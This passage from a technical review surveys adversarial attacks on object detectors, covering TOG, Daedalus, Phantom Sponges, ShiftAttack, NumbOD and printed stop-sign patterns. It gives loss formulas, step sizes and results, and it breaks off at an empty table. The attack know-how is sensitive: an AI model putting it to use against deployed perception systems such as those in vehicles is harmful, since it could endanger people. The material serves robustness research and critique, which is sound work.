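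As with DAG, transfer depends more on the backbone than on the rest of the detector. The accuracy of the anchor-free FCOS and the transformer-based DETR falls to almost zero because their ResNet-50 backbones resemble the source detector's ResNet-101. Even TOG, which attacks the outputs, transfers well to them. YOLOX, which has a different kind of backbone, keeps the most accuracy in every column.

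Attacking the features isn't enough by itself, though. An attacker also has to choose how to distort them, and a choice that suits one backbone may fail on another. NRDM, an older feature attack, amounts to OSFD with k set to 1. With perturbations generated on the same Faster R-CNN, it left the seven detectors with a mean of 14.7%, slightly worse than TOG. Another feature attack, FDA, did well with perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN. But when Ding and colleagues generated them on the Mask R-CNN with the Swin backbone, FDA left a mean of 43.7%, against 12.3% for TOG.

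OSFD also depends heavily on its transformations. Without any of them, it leaves a mean of 19.5%, worse than TOG with its random resizing. Removing just one of them, whether rotation, resizing or blur, leaves between 4.6% and 6.2%, so any two provide most of the benefit.

Winter and colleagues tested OSFD independently in 2026 and found that it transferred best of the four attacks in their benchmark. Perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 removed 97% of FCOS's mAP and 93% of DETR's, but only 15% of the mAP of DINO, a newer transformer-based detector with a large Swin backbone. Perturbations from a Mask R-CNN with a smaller Swin backbone removed 40% of DINO's mAP, which again suggests that a related backbone helps the attack transfer.

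OSFD took 44 seconds per image in the benchmark, so it lacks the speed that was half the reason for UEA. Its perturbations were also more visible than their peak change of 7 levels, the smallest in the benchmark, would suggest. LPIPS compares images by the features a classification network extracts from them, and a lower score means a less visible change. OSFD's perturbations from YOLOv3 scored 0.19, while those of another attack with a peak change of 10 levels scored 0.11. Winter and colleagues found changes hard to see below about 0.2, so OSFD's are close to being noticeable.

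### A return to the detector's outputs

*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at AAAI in 2025, uses the final boxes and class scores because every detector has them, whatever its internal design. It therefore also works on detectors without an RPN, such as Sparse R-CNN.

For each object, NumbOD selects the predicted boxes with the highest IoU, and makes a second selection from the boxes that also have the correct label. One loss pulls the corners of the chosen boxes towards the top left corner of the image, and another lowers the score of the true class and raises the background score. The box loss grows only linearly with distance once a box is far from its target, so distant corners can't dominate the gradient the way R-AP's squared distance to 100,000 can.

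NumbOD's third loss doesn't involve the detector. It splits the image into coarse and fine components with a wavelet transform, then favours changes to the finest component and penalises changes to the coarsest. With the simplest wavelet, brightening a block of two by two pixels evenly changes only the coarse component, while brightening two diagonally opposite pixels and darkening the other two by the same amount changes only the finest. Zhou, Li and colleagues chose fine patterns because neural networks rely heavily on texture and such changes are harder to see.

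NumbOD limits each colour value to a change of 8 levels. On 5,000 COCO images, it reduced the mAP of nine detectors, measured at an IoU of 0.5, from between 48% and 61% to at most 5.5%. Sparse R-CNN fell from 47.6% to 3.6%, and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, fell from 60.8% to 1.7%.

Zhou, Li and colleagues call NumbOD "model-agnostic" in the sense that an attacker can run the same procedure on many detectors, not that one perturbation fools many detectors, which was the aim of UEA and OSFD. All the NumbOD results are white-box, with a new perturbation for each detector, and the paper includes no transfer tests. On Faster R-CNN, NumbOD had little room to improve on older attacks. With the same perturbation limit of 8 levels, DAG had already reduced the detector's score from 51.0% to 3.4%, and NumbOD reduced it to 0.4%. The gain was larger on VFNet, an anchor-free single-shot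 detector to which DAG doesn't apply. TOG reduced VFNet's score to 12.9%, and NumbOD reduced it to 5.5%.

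## Attacks on single-shot detectors and on non-maximum suppression

Single-shot detectors such as SSD and YOLO have no region proposal network (RPN), so DAG and R-AP have no proposals to compute a gradient from. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attacks these detectors through the training loss, which every detector has. Other attacks target non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that deletes overlapping boxes. They either produce many boxes that NMS can't delete or make it delete the wrong ones.

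### Why attacks on proposals don't run on SSD or YOLO

DAG, R-AP and UEA all rely on the scores or box offsets of proposals, which a single-shot detector never computes.

A single-shot detector exposes its final output at every position of its grids. For the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, YOLOv3 outputs 25 numbers for each of its 10,647 boxes: four for the box, one for objectness and 20 for the classes. SSD300 also outputs 25 numbers for each of its 8,732 default boxes, but has a "background" score instead of objectness. Both detectors therefore output more than 200,000 numbers per image, and an attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient for any of them.

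Single-shot detectors are easier to attack in one respect, because they score the same anchors on every image. The attacker's list of targets is therefore complete from the start and stays valid during the attack, whereas an RPN may replace DAG's targets with new proposals.

The published DAG procedure does not apply to single-shot detectors, but the idea behind it does, although Chow and colleagues write that DAG "cannot be applied or extended" to them. *LipSSD* (2026) reports running DAG for 100 steps on an SSD, presumably with default boxes in place of proposals. The SSD scored 78.7% mAP on clean PASCAL VOC images and at most 2.6% under each of six attacks, including DAG.

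### Turning the training loss into an attack

TOG stands for Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient. It starts from the loss used to train the detector. For YOLOv3, training matches each real object to one box and minimises this sum:

L = Σ over matched boxes of [ −log Cᵢ + λ₁ · boxᵢ + classᵢ ] + λ₂ · Σ over unmatched boxes of [ −log(1 − Cᵢ) ]

Cᵢ is the objectness of box i, between 0 and 1. The term boxᵢ is the squared error in the box's centre and in the square roots of its width and height, and classᵢ is the error in its class probabilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

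The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

x ← clip( x ± α · sign(∇ₓ L(x, O)) )

O is the list of objects that the loss treats as correct. In training, this is the true list, but an attacker can substitute another list and either lower the loss (minus sign) or raise it (plus sign). Clipping keeps every colour value within ε of its original value.

Chow and colleagues use 10 steps, with α = 0.008 and ε = 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. These equal about 2 brightness levels per step and 8 in total, so a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit at the fourth step.

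Signed steps on a single-shot detector's loss were not new. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) had already used them on the class loss and the box loss of SSD. TOG's contribution is to choose the list O and the direction of the step so as to cause a particular failure:

| Version | List O | Loss terms | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | The real objects | All | Raise |
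| Vanishing | Empty | Objectness | Lower |
| Fabrication | Empty | Objectness | Raise |
| Mislabelling | The detected objects, with wrong labels | All | Lower |

The untargeted version makes the detector's output wrong without aiming for a particular error. The mislabelling version uses the whole loss, even though it is meant to change only the labels. Apart from the labels, the entries in O match the detector's original output, so the objectness and box terms keep the boxes in place while the class term changes their labels.

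The vanishing and fabrication attacks both use L with O empty. No box then has a match, so only the last sum in L remains. That sum is zero if every objectness is 0, and it grows without limit as any objectness approaches 1. The vanishing attack lowers the sum to hide objects, while the fabrication attack raises it to create false detections. On the clean image, both attacks compute the same gradient and step in opposite directions.

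The slope of −log(1 − C) with respect to the raw objectness score is C, so the boxes that the detector is most confident about have the most influence on the gradient. In a vanishing attack, a box loses influence as its confidence falls. A fabrication attack starts with the boxes that are closest to being detections, and boxes on plain background contribute little until their scores rise.

SSD has no objectness score, but the same method works with its background class. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) writes the class loss of such a detector as the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class for matched boxes, and of the background class for the rest. If the list of ground-truth objects is empty, no boxes are matched and only the background term remains. An attacker can lower this term to make every box look like background, or raise it to make every box look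 like an object.

### A vanishing step on one grid cell

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one cell of a YOLOv3 grid lies on a dog and has three boxes, and the image has only three brightness values. The slopes in the table show how much a box's raw objectness score rises when a given pixel gets one level brighter.

| Box | Raw score | Objectness | Slopes for the three pixels | Objectness after a vanishing step | Objectness after a fabrication step |
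|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 0.05 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The gradient is the sum of each box's slopes multiplied by its objectness, which is (0.36, −0.13, −0.05). TOG keeps only the signs, so a 2-level step of its vanishing attack changes the pixels by (−2, +2, +2). The raw score of box 1 changes by −0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.8, and its objectness falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If the cell's probability for "dog" stays at 0.95, the box's final score drops from 0.86 to 0.76.

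Box 3 moves the wrong way because its objectness of 0.05 gives it almost no weight in the sum. That weight more than doubles for the next step. If the slopes stay the same, two more steps bring all three boxes below 0.4.

A fabrication step from the same starting point changes the pixels by (+2, −2, −2). It raises the scores of the two boxes that already scored high and lowers the score of the third.

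### Results on YOLOv3 and SSD

Chow and colleagues tested all versions on the full PASCAL VOC 2007 test set and on 5,000 COCO images. These are the mAP percentages for the single-shot detectors. TOG also works on Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, most likely | Mislabelling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
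| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (COCO) | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

In the "most likely" column, the attacker's target for each object is the wrong class that the detector already rates highest, and in the "least likely" column it is the class that the detector rates lowest.

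Every version reduces the detector's accuracy to nearly zero within 10 steps. An untargeted attack, including detection, takes from 0.39 seconds per image on SSD300 to 0.98 seconds on YOLOv3 with Darknet-53. It changes at least 97% of the pixels because a signed step changes every pixel value whose gradient isn't exactly zero.

SSD has a higher mAP than YOLOv3 under the vanishing attack, perhaps partly because mAP depends only on the ranking of the boxes. SSD keeps even very low-scoring boxes, so a dog whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.02 still counts as found if no false box outranks it. Fabrication produces false boxes that outrank the real ones, which would explain why it lowers SSD's mAP more than vanishing does.

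The first TOG paper defined fabrication differently. Its fabrication attack used the detector's own output on the clean image as the list O and increased the whole loss, which makes it almost the same as the later untargeted attack. That version reduced SSD512's accuracy from 79.83% to 8.34%, while the later untargeted attack reduced it from the same 79.83% to 0.74%. The implementation therefore probably changed as well as the name.

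### How often a targeted attack gets what it wants

A fall in mAP doesn't show that a targeted attack caused the intended failure, so Chow and colleagues defined a success rate for each targeted version:

- **Vanishing:** the share of the originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack.
- **Fabrication:** the share of images in which the detector returns more boxes than before. One extra box is enough, which makes this a lenient test.
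- **Mislabelling:** the share of the originally detected objects that still have a well-placed box and now carry the attacker's chosen label.

In mislabelling attacks, most objects took the chosen label when it was the most likely wrong class. When it was the least likely class, nearly all objects still got a wrong label, but on every detector fewer than 80% got the chosen one. Yet mAP is lower in the least-likely case, because any wrong label counts against the detector. The mAP figures therefore understate how hard it is to force a particular wrong label, such as "umbrella" for a stop sign.

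Chow and colleagues also counted the objects that three of the detectors found at different confidence thresholds. Vanishing lowered the count at every threshold, fabrication raised it sharply, and mislabelling left it almost unchanged. These counts are good evidence that the versions behave differently, which mAP alone can't show.

### One perturbation for every image

Even 0.4 seconds per image is too slow for live video, so Chow and colleagues also trained a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes the detector miss the objects in any image. They trained it with 50 passes over 12,800 images and kept the same limit of 0.031 on the perturbation's size.

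| Detector | Clean mAP (%) | mAP under the universal perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 83.43 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 72.51 | 20.44 |
| SSD300 | 78.09 | 31.80 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (COCO) | 54.89 | 12.73 |

The universal pattern is much weaker than a perturbation made for each image, especially on SSD512, which keeps more than half its accuracy. Its main advantage is that it is fast enough for live video. For the MobileNet detector, adding the pattern to an image takes 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for a separate vanishing attack. Training the pattern took 8 hours, so it saves computing time overall only after about 78,000 images, or 52 minutes of video at 25 frames per second.

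Chow and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker can apply the finished pattern without access to the detector. But computing the pattern requires the detector's weights, so the attack is white-box against that detector.

Researchers still use the approach on newer detectors. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Phuc, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) raises the training loss of YOLOv8 and other detectors, but changes only the pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently reports. The attack uses the gradient itself, not just its sign, and stops once it reaches a chosen distortion or success rate. Among the YOLOv8 models, the smallest was the easiest to fool and the largest the hardest.

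They report success rates above 80% at a distortion of 10%, which is larger than it sounds. They measure distortion as one minus the correlation between the clean and attacked images. To reach 10%, noise unrelated to the image would need a standard deviation almost half that of the image. For an image whose brightness has a standard deviation of 60 levels, that is about 29 levels, while TOG's limit is 8.

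### Daedalus and boxes too small to overlap

In the TOG attacks, NMS still works and deletes fabricated boxes that overlap. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) aims to disable NMS by making the boxes overlap so little that none are deleted.

The finest grid of YOLOv3 has one cell for every 8 pixels. Two square boxes whose centres are 8 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.85 if they are 100 pixels wide, and NMS deletes one of them. If they are 10 pixels wide, their IoU is 0.11 and NMS keeps both. Boxes 8 pixels wide don't overlap at all.

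Daedalus has to do two things: raise the boxes' scores so that they pass the confidence filter, and reduce their overlap. Wang and colleagues compared three losses, each averaged over all boxes of the attacked classes:

- f₁ = (s − 1)² + the mean IoU with the other boxes
- f₂ = (s − 1)² + a² + the mean of 1/d² over the other boxes
- f₃ = (s − 1)² + a²

Here s is the box's objectness multiplied by its highest class probability, a is the share of the image that the box covers, and d is the distance between the centres of two boxes. The attack reduces both the loss and the size of the perturbation, and searches for the best balance between them. The first loss measures overlap directly, which can mean comparing up to 57 million pairs when there are 10,647 boxes, while the third does not compare pairs.

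On ten COCO images, f₃ was the fastest and most reliable. It averaged 1,337 seconds per image, compared with 1,549 for f₂ and 2,376 for f₁. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it cut the loss by a chosen fraction γ, which they call the attack's confidence. At γ = 0.6, f₃ succeeded on all ten images, f₂ on nine and f₁ on four. But each loss is measured against its own starting value, so the same γ may correspond to different numbers of surviving boxes.

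It's unclear how much the shrinking contributes. A 100 by 100 pixel box covers 5.8% of a 416 by 416 image, so the area term, a², is 0.003. If the box's score is 0.1, the score term is 0.81. The area term therefore matters mainly for very large boxes, and much of the effect may come from raising the scores of boxes that were already small. More than three quarters of YOLOv3's boxes lie on its finest grid. All three losses contain the score term, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking.

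### False positives under Daedalus

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on YOLOv3 and measured the false-positive rate, the share of returned boxes that are wrong. It was at least 90% even at γ = 0.1, and reached 99.9% for stronger attacks. The mAP, which was between 45% and 59% before the attack, fell to at most 17.8%, and to zero once γ exceeded 0.2. They used 10 images for each value of γ, except 0.3 and 0.7, for which they used 100.

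On 100 clean images, YOLOv3 returned 812 boxes, or about eight per image. On the attacked versions, it returned 286,469, or nearly 2,900 per image.

One version of the attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible, but it changed most of them. Wang and colleagues explain that each grid cell makes its own predictions, so any cell the attack leaves alone still produces normal detections. Stronger attacks also need much more distortion. In the version that limits the L2 norm, the average distortion, as Wang and colleagues measure it, was 19 times as high at γ = 0.7 as at γ = 0.3.

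They tried several ways to restore the detector:

- **Changing the NMS threshold.** Thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 made little difference. But a higher threshold makes NMS delete fewer boxes, so the more promising test would have been to lower it below 0.5.
- **Soft-NMS.** This variant lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. It failed too, as one would expect when the boxes hardly overlap.
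- **Deleting small boxes.** Removing boxes smaller than about 65 by 65 pixels barely changed the false-positive rate or mAP. The rate is a poor guide here. If a filter removed 95% of 2,900 false boxes, 145 would remain beside eight real ones, and the rate would still be about 95%.
- **Cleaning the image.** An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct clean images, improved the results slightly, but at least 60% of the boxes were still false.

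Wang and colleagues also attacked RetinaNet and SSD, and computed perturbations that worked on these two and YOLOv3 at once. Of the 1,696 object-detection projects they surveyed on GitHub, 55% used one of the three, often with the same published weights. An attacker who targets all three may therefore have the victim's exact weights without knowing it. Wang and colleagues show the joint attack only on example images and don't give its false-positive rate. A printed poster of the perturbation also worked indoors, from up to 1.8 metres away at the largest size.

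### Phantom Sponges and the time NMS takes

Thousands of surviving boxes also take time to process. YOLO's network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but NMS has more work to do when more boxes pass the confidence filter. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) slows the detector down by increasing the number of boxes that pass, while trying to leave its real detections intact.

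They call the worst-case time complexity of NMS factorial in the number of boxes, but it is quadratic. If no box overlaps another, NMS compares the first of n boxes with n − 1 others, the second with n − 2, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) accordingly models the time as constant for small numbers of boxes and proportional to n² for large ones.

Phantom Sponges is a universal perturbation. Its loss has three terms:

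1. **More boxes.** For each box that fails the confidence filter, the loss adds the gap between its score and the threshold of 0.25. Once a box passes, the term stops pushing its score up and concentrates on the others.
2. **Smaller boxes.** The loss adds the average area of the boxes that pass, so that they overlap less and NMS deletes fewer in each round.
3. **Preserved detections.** For each object found in the clean image, the loss adds one minus the highest IoU with any final box in the attacked image.

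The attack also pushes all the false boxes towards one class, such as "car". When NMS processes each class separately, 19,200 boxes in one class can require 184 million comparisons, while the same number spread evenly over 80 classes requires at most 2.3 million. The choice of class hardly matters in another common implementation, which processes all classes in one pass.

Shapira and colleagues trained the perturbation on 1,500 driving photographs and tested it on 500 others with the small version of YOLOv5:

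| Perturbation | Boxes reaching NMS | NMS time (ms) | Original objects still found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 | 100 |
| Smaller, with detections preserved | 9,000 | 13 | 77 |
| Larger, without that term | 19,200 | 37.1 | 18 |

The stealthier version raised the total time per image by 45%. In a test on 15 driving videos, the time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. Shapira and colleagues call this a 251% increase, but the increase is about 150%. The video test used the larger perturbation, not the one that preserved 77% of the objects.

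The attack preserves detections best when all the images have a similar layout. On driving scenes, the perturbation puts its phantom objects towards the sides of the image, away from the centre, where real objects usually appear. On the more varied PASCAL VOC photographs, the attack with the same settings got only 3,000 boxes into NMS and preserved 72% of the objects.

The slowdown didn't transfer to detectors left out of training. When Shapira and colleagues applied the larger YOLOv5 perturbation to YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, at most 10 boxes reached NMS and the time didn't rise. Those detectors also found only 10% and 5% of their original objects, respectively, so the perturbation in effect became a vanishing attack. A single perturbation trained on all three detectors sent between 11,800 and 14,500 boxes to NMS on each.

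One defence is to cap the number of boxes that enter NMS. Shapira and colleagues object that a cap could also discard real objects, but a cap that keeps the highest-scoring boxes would probably remove phantoms before most real objects, because the attack's loss stops raising a phantom's score at 0.25. An attacker could push the phantoms' scores higher, but would then need a larger perturbation or fewer phantoms.

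NMS takes a negligible share of the time on a powerful graphics processor, but *Overload* (2023) points out that it matters on edge devices, the small computers built into products such as cameras and cars. Overload, a later attack, maximises the boxes' confidence. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that it can increase the time per image tenfold. The survey also describes an attack that flips bits of the detector's weights in memory instead of changing the image. Flipping 31 bits added as much as 71.6 milliseconds.

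*TrackFlood* (2026) found that a flood of detections from any of the NMS-free detectors it studied could still overload the tracker, the program that follows objects from one frame to the next.

### ShiftAttack and badly placed boxes

Daedalus and Phantom Sponges stop NMS from deleting boxes, whereas ShiftAttack (2024) makes it delete the boxes that fit an object well. Winter and colleagues describe the attack as raising the confidence of poorly fitting boxes until they replace the better ones.

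Suppose a dog fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels. One box of the same size lies 10 pixels to the right of the dog and scores 0.95. Another lies 40 pixels to the right and scores 0.40. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.54 with each other, so NMS with a threshold of 0.45 normally keeps the better box and removes the worse one. If the attack raises the worse box's score to 0.97, NMS keeps that box and removes the better one. The remaining box has an IoU of only 0.43 with the dog, which is too low to count as a match on PASCAL VOC.

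The attack can make NMS keep a badly placed box instead of a better one by raising the score of a box the detector has already computed. It doesn't have to move any box or change any label. The two boxes must overlap enough for NMS to treat them as duplicates, so the method can't move a detection to an arbitrary place in the image.

ShiftAttack counts as successful on an object only if no correct box remains and a misplaced box with the same label still overlaps it by a set amount. This excludes objects that vanish or change class. Winter and colleagues note that the success rate is hard to compare with those of other attacks, because each attack's success is measured against its own goal.

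## Patches and printed objects that fool detectors

The attacks described so far change an image after the camera has taken it. An attacker who can't reach the camera's data has to change something in the scene, for example by sticking a printed pattern on a road sign. The printer alters the colours, and the sign's apparent size, angle and lighting vary as a car drives towards it. In 2017 it was unclear whether any printed pattern could fool a detector under those conditions.

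### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that existing attacks posed little danger to self-driving cars. They perturbed photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, some against YOLO and some against a road-sign classifier, then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them again. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those perturbed by an iterative attack on YOLO. From 1.5 metres the figures were 28% and 27%, so the perturbation had stopped working. Full-size printed signs rarely fooled YOLO from a moving car either.

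However, signs perturbed in a single step against the classifier fooled YOLO better from further away. YOLO detected 47% of them at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the matching unaltered signs. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarser patterns that the classifier attack produced, which a camera can still pick up at a distance.

Evtimov and colleagues had meanwhile fooled two road-sign classifiers from many distances and angles by covering real stop signs with posters and stickers. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of those signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. The paper gives no detection rates, on the grounds that the effect was too strong to need a significance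 test.

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' input, which was already cropped closely around the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. This removes most of the variation in size and position. A detector has to find its own box and never places it perfectly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different part of the box each time.

The October result shows that these particular signs didn't transfer from two small classifiers to two detectors. It is weak evidence about signs designed to fool a detector, because Evtimov and colleagues had never computed a gradient through a detector. Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown such a sign, and that they were not claiming that detectors were immune. Their July attempt was also weak evidence for immunity, because it attacked YOLO's whole output at once, including box coordinates, and didn't account for distance.

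By December, three of the four had made such signs themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, took frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs, mapped one shared pattern onto the sign in every frame, and adjusted the pattern to lower Faster R-CNN's "stop sign" score averaged over the frames. When they pasted three such patterns into video digitally, the detector found the sign in only 12 of 260 frames. The printed versions did much worse:

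| Printed pattern | Frames with altered sign detected | Frames with unaltered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3, by far the most altered | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly worked. The comparison may understate the effect of all three, because the unaltered signs were 20 inches across and the altered ones 30, and smaller signs are harder to detect. But the third pattern's success depended on the background. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 13 of 77 frames when it was in front of trees, and in 65 of 132 when it was against the sky. Those 65 included 48 of the 51 frames taken at close range, so a car would probably have recognised the sign before reaching it. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign, like a sticker, succeeded only occasionally.

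Xie and colleagues had used DAG to fool Faster R-CNN digitally earlier the same year, so these adversarial examples, which Lu and colleagues describe as the first to fool detectors, were at most the first printed ones.

### Averaging the loss over random transformations

A perturbation computed for one photograph needs to work only at the size and angle in that photograph. Athalye and colleagues, working on classifiers, instead computed the loss on many randomly transformed copies and minimised the average, a method they called expectation over transformation. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, write it in roughly this form:

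minimise E[ L( M_t(b, s), y′ ) ] + c · ‖s − s₀‖²

Here, s is the altered sign, s₀ is the original and y′ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. M_t rotates, resizes or shifts the sign according to a random transformation t and pastes it onto a random background b. E is the average over backgrounds and transformations, which the attacker estimates from a random sample at each step. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original sign. A smaller c gives a more conspicuous and more robust pattern.

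Averaging over distances can change which pattern an attacker picks. Suppose the "stop sign" class leads by 1.5 at each of three distances. A fine pattern would cut the lead by 6 at close range, 1 at medium range and 0 at long range, while a coarse one would cut it by 3, 3 and 2. An attacker who uses only the close photograph picks the fine pattern, which fails at the other two distances. The average reduction is 2.3 for the fine pattern and 2.7 for the coarse one, so an attacker who averages picks the coarse pattern, which works at all three.

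Lu, Sibai and Fabry's December signs already relied on averaging, but over real video frames. Random transformations supply as many views as the attacker wants, but they protect the pattern only against changes that the attacker thought to include.

### ShapeShifter and the proposals of Faster R-CNN

Chen and colleagues applied the method to a Faster R-CNN with an Inception-v2 backbone. They replaced a classifier's single loss with the second stage's classification loss, averaged over all proposals, to push the detector to give every box on the sign the wrong label.

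To avoid differentiating through NMS, ShapeShifter runs the RPN on the current image at every step, treats the surviving boxes as constants, and computes the gradient through the second stage alone. The gradient doesn't account for how the boxes will move, but the attack updates its proposals at each step, whereas DAG keeps its original list. Chen and colleagues found that treating the boxes as constants was a good enough approximation in practice.

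They altered only the red part of the sign so that a person could still read the white lettering. They thought the sign that had worked for Lu and colleagues was hard even for people to see against its background.

Chen and colleagues made three stop signs, intending the detector to label one as a person, one as a sports ball and one as anything but a stop sign. They photographed each sign indoors 15 times, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The "person" sign produced the intended label in 13 photographs and the "sports ball" sign in 6, though each misled the detector in 14. The untargeted sign misled it in 11. Fainter versions did much worse, and the faint "person" sign succeeded in only 2 of 15 photographs. All three stronger signs failed at 60 degrees, a distortion the team hadn't simulated.

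They also filmed the strong signs from a car driving slowly across a car park, starting about 200 feet away. An ordinary stop sign stood next to each altered one, and the detector found the ordinary sign in every frame.

| Sign | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
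| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is much stronger evidence than the 2017 experiments, because the ordinary sign is a control in the same light and at the same distance. In most frames the detector missed the targeted signs instead of giving them the chosen label, so forcing a label was again harder than preventing a correct detection. The results also varied with the conditions. The detector recognised the untargeted sign indoors at 25 feet with 91% confidence, but never on the drive.

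The patterns transferred unevenly to seven other detectors. In 15 indoor photographs of each sign, a Faster R-CNN with an Inception-ResNet-v2 backbone detected a stop sign in 1 photograph of the "person" sign, none of the "sports ball" sign and 12 of the untargeted sign. A Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 detected one in 13, 15 and 15. SSD with Inception-v2 still detected the sign in 40 of the 45 photographs, even though it shared a backbone with the detector that Chen and colleagues had attacked, which usually helped digital perturbations transfer.

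### Posters and stickers against YOLOv2

The signs that Lu and colleagues had tested in October came from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. Their 2018 paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, extended their classifier attack to the YOLOv2 detector with two new losses.

The disappearance loss is the highest "stop sign" probability in any box of any grid cell. The attack lowers it until no box passes the detection threshold. Unlike DAG's loss, which sums over many boxes, this loss depends on one box at a time. If two boxes score 0.9 and 0.7, only the first supplies a gradient until its score falls below 0.7, and then only the second does.

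The creation loss is meant to make YOLOv2 detect a stop sign where there is none. It raises the confidence that a box contains an object until it passes 0.2, then raises the box's probability of "stop sign". The detector in these experiments reported a box when the product of the two was at least 0.1, so a box with a confidence of 0.2 needed a class probability of only 0.5.

Eykholt and colleagues noticed in early trials that a pattern failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation. They also used a printability term, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce faithfully, and a smoothness term, the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with values 0, 200, 0, 200 has a total variation of 600, while 0, 0, 200, 200 has only 200.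 From twice the distance, where each pair of pixels blurs into one, the first row becomes a uniform 100, 100 and the second is still 0, 200. Smooth patterns therefore worked from further away.

They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, and filmed from 30 feet (9 metres) until the sign left the view. They then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos, although they had computed the patterns only on YOLOv2. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

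| Detector | Pattern | Indoors (%) | Outdoors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Poster | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| YOLOv2 | Stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9 | 18.9 |

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Eykholt and colleagues report no figures for an unaltered sign. The detector might have missed the sign in some of these frames anyway, especially as the sign left the picture. The Faster R-CNN results are particularly uncertain because that detector reported only boxes with a confidence of at least 80%, so an attack that lowered the confidence from 95% to 75% would count as a success. The sharp fall outdoors is more informative, since it appears in every row.

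The creation attack was less developed. Several copies of a sticker on a cupboard or an office wall made YOLOv2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a practical objection to altered stop signs. Computing and printing a pattern takes skill and effort, while anyone can put a bag over a sign or knock it over. Signs also go missing for ordinary reasons, so a self-driving car has to cope with their absence anyway. The objection applies well to attacks on a single sign but less well to a patch that works from elsewhere in the scene, because a bag over one object can't hide all the others.

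### DPatch and patches away from the object

In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) designed a small square patch that sits in a corner of the image and stops the detector from finding objects elsewhere. To train it, they replaced the list of real objects with a single entry containing the patch's own box and a label they chose, then changed the patch's pixels to lower the detector's training loss. TOG's vanishing attack uses an empty list in much the same way.

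The attack uses the same procedure on Faster R-CNN and YOLO, but the loss acts on different parts of each. In Faster R-CNN, it trains the patch to make the RPN propose only the patch's area and the second stage give that region the chosen label. In YOLO, it trains the patch to raise the confidence of the grid cells that contain it and lower the confidence of all the others. Both losses include the box coordinates as well as the class.

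For the untargeted patch, the paper is inconsistent. Its formula raises the loss on the real objects, while its account of the training again uses the patch's box, with the label set to 0. These are the mAP results on PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 (%) | YOLO (%) |
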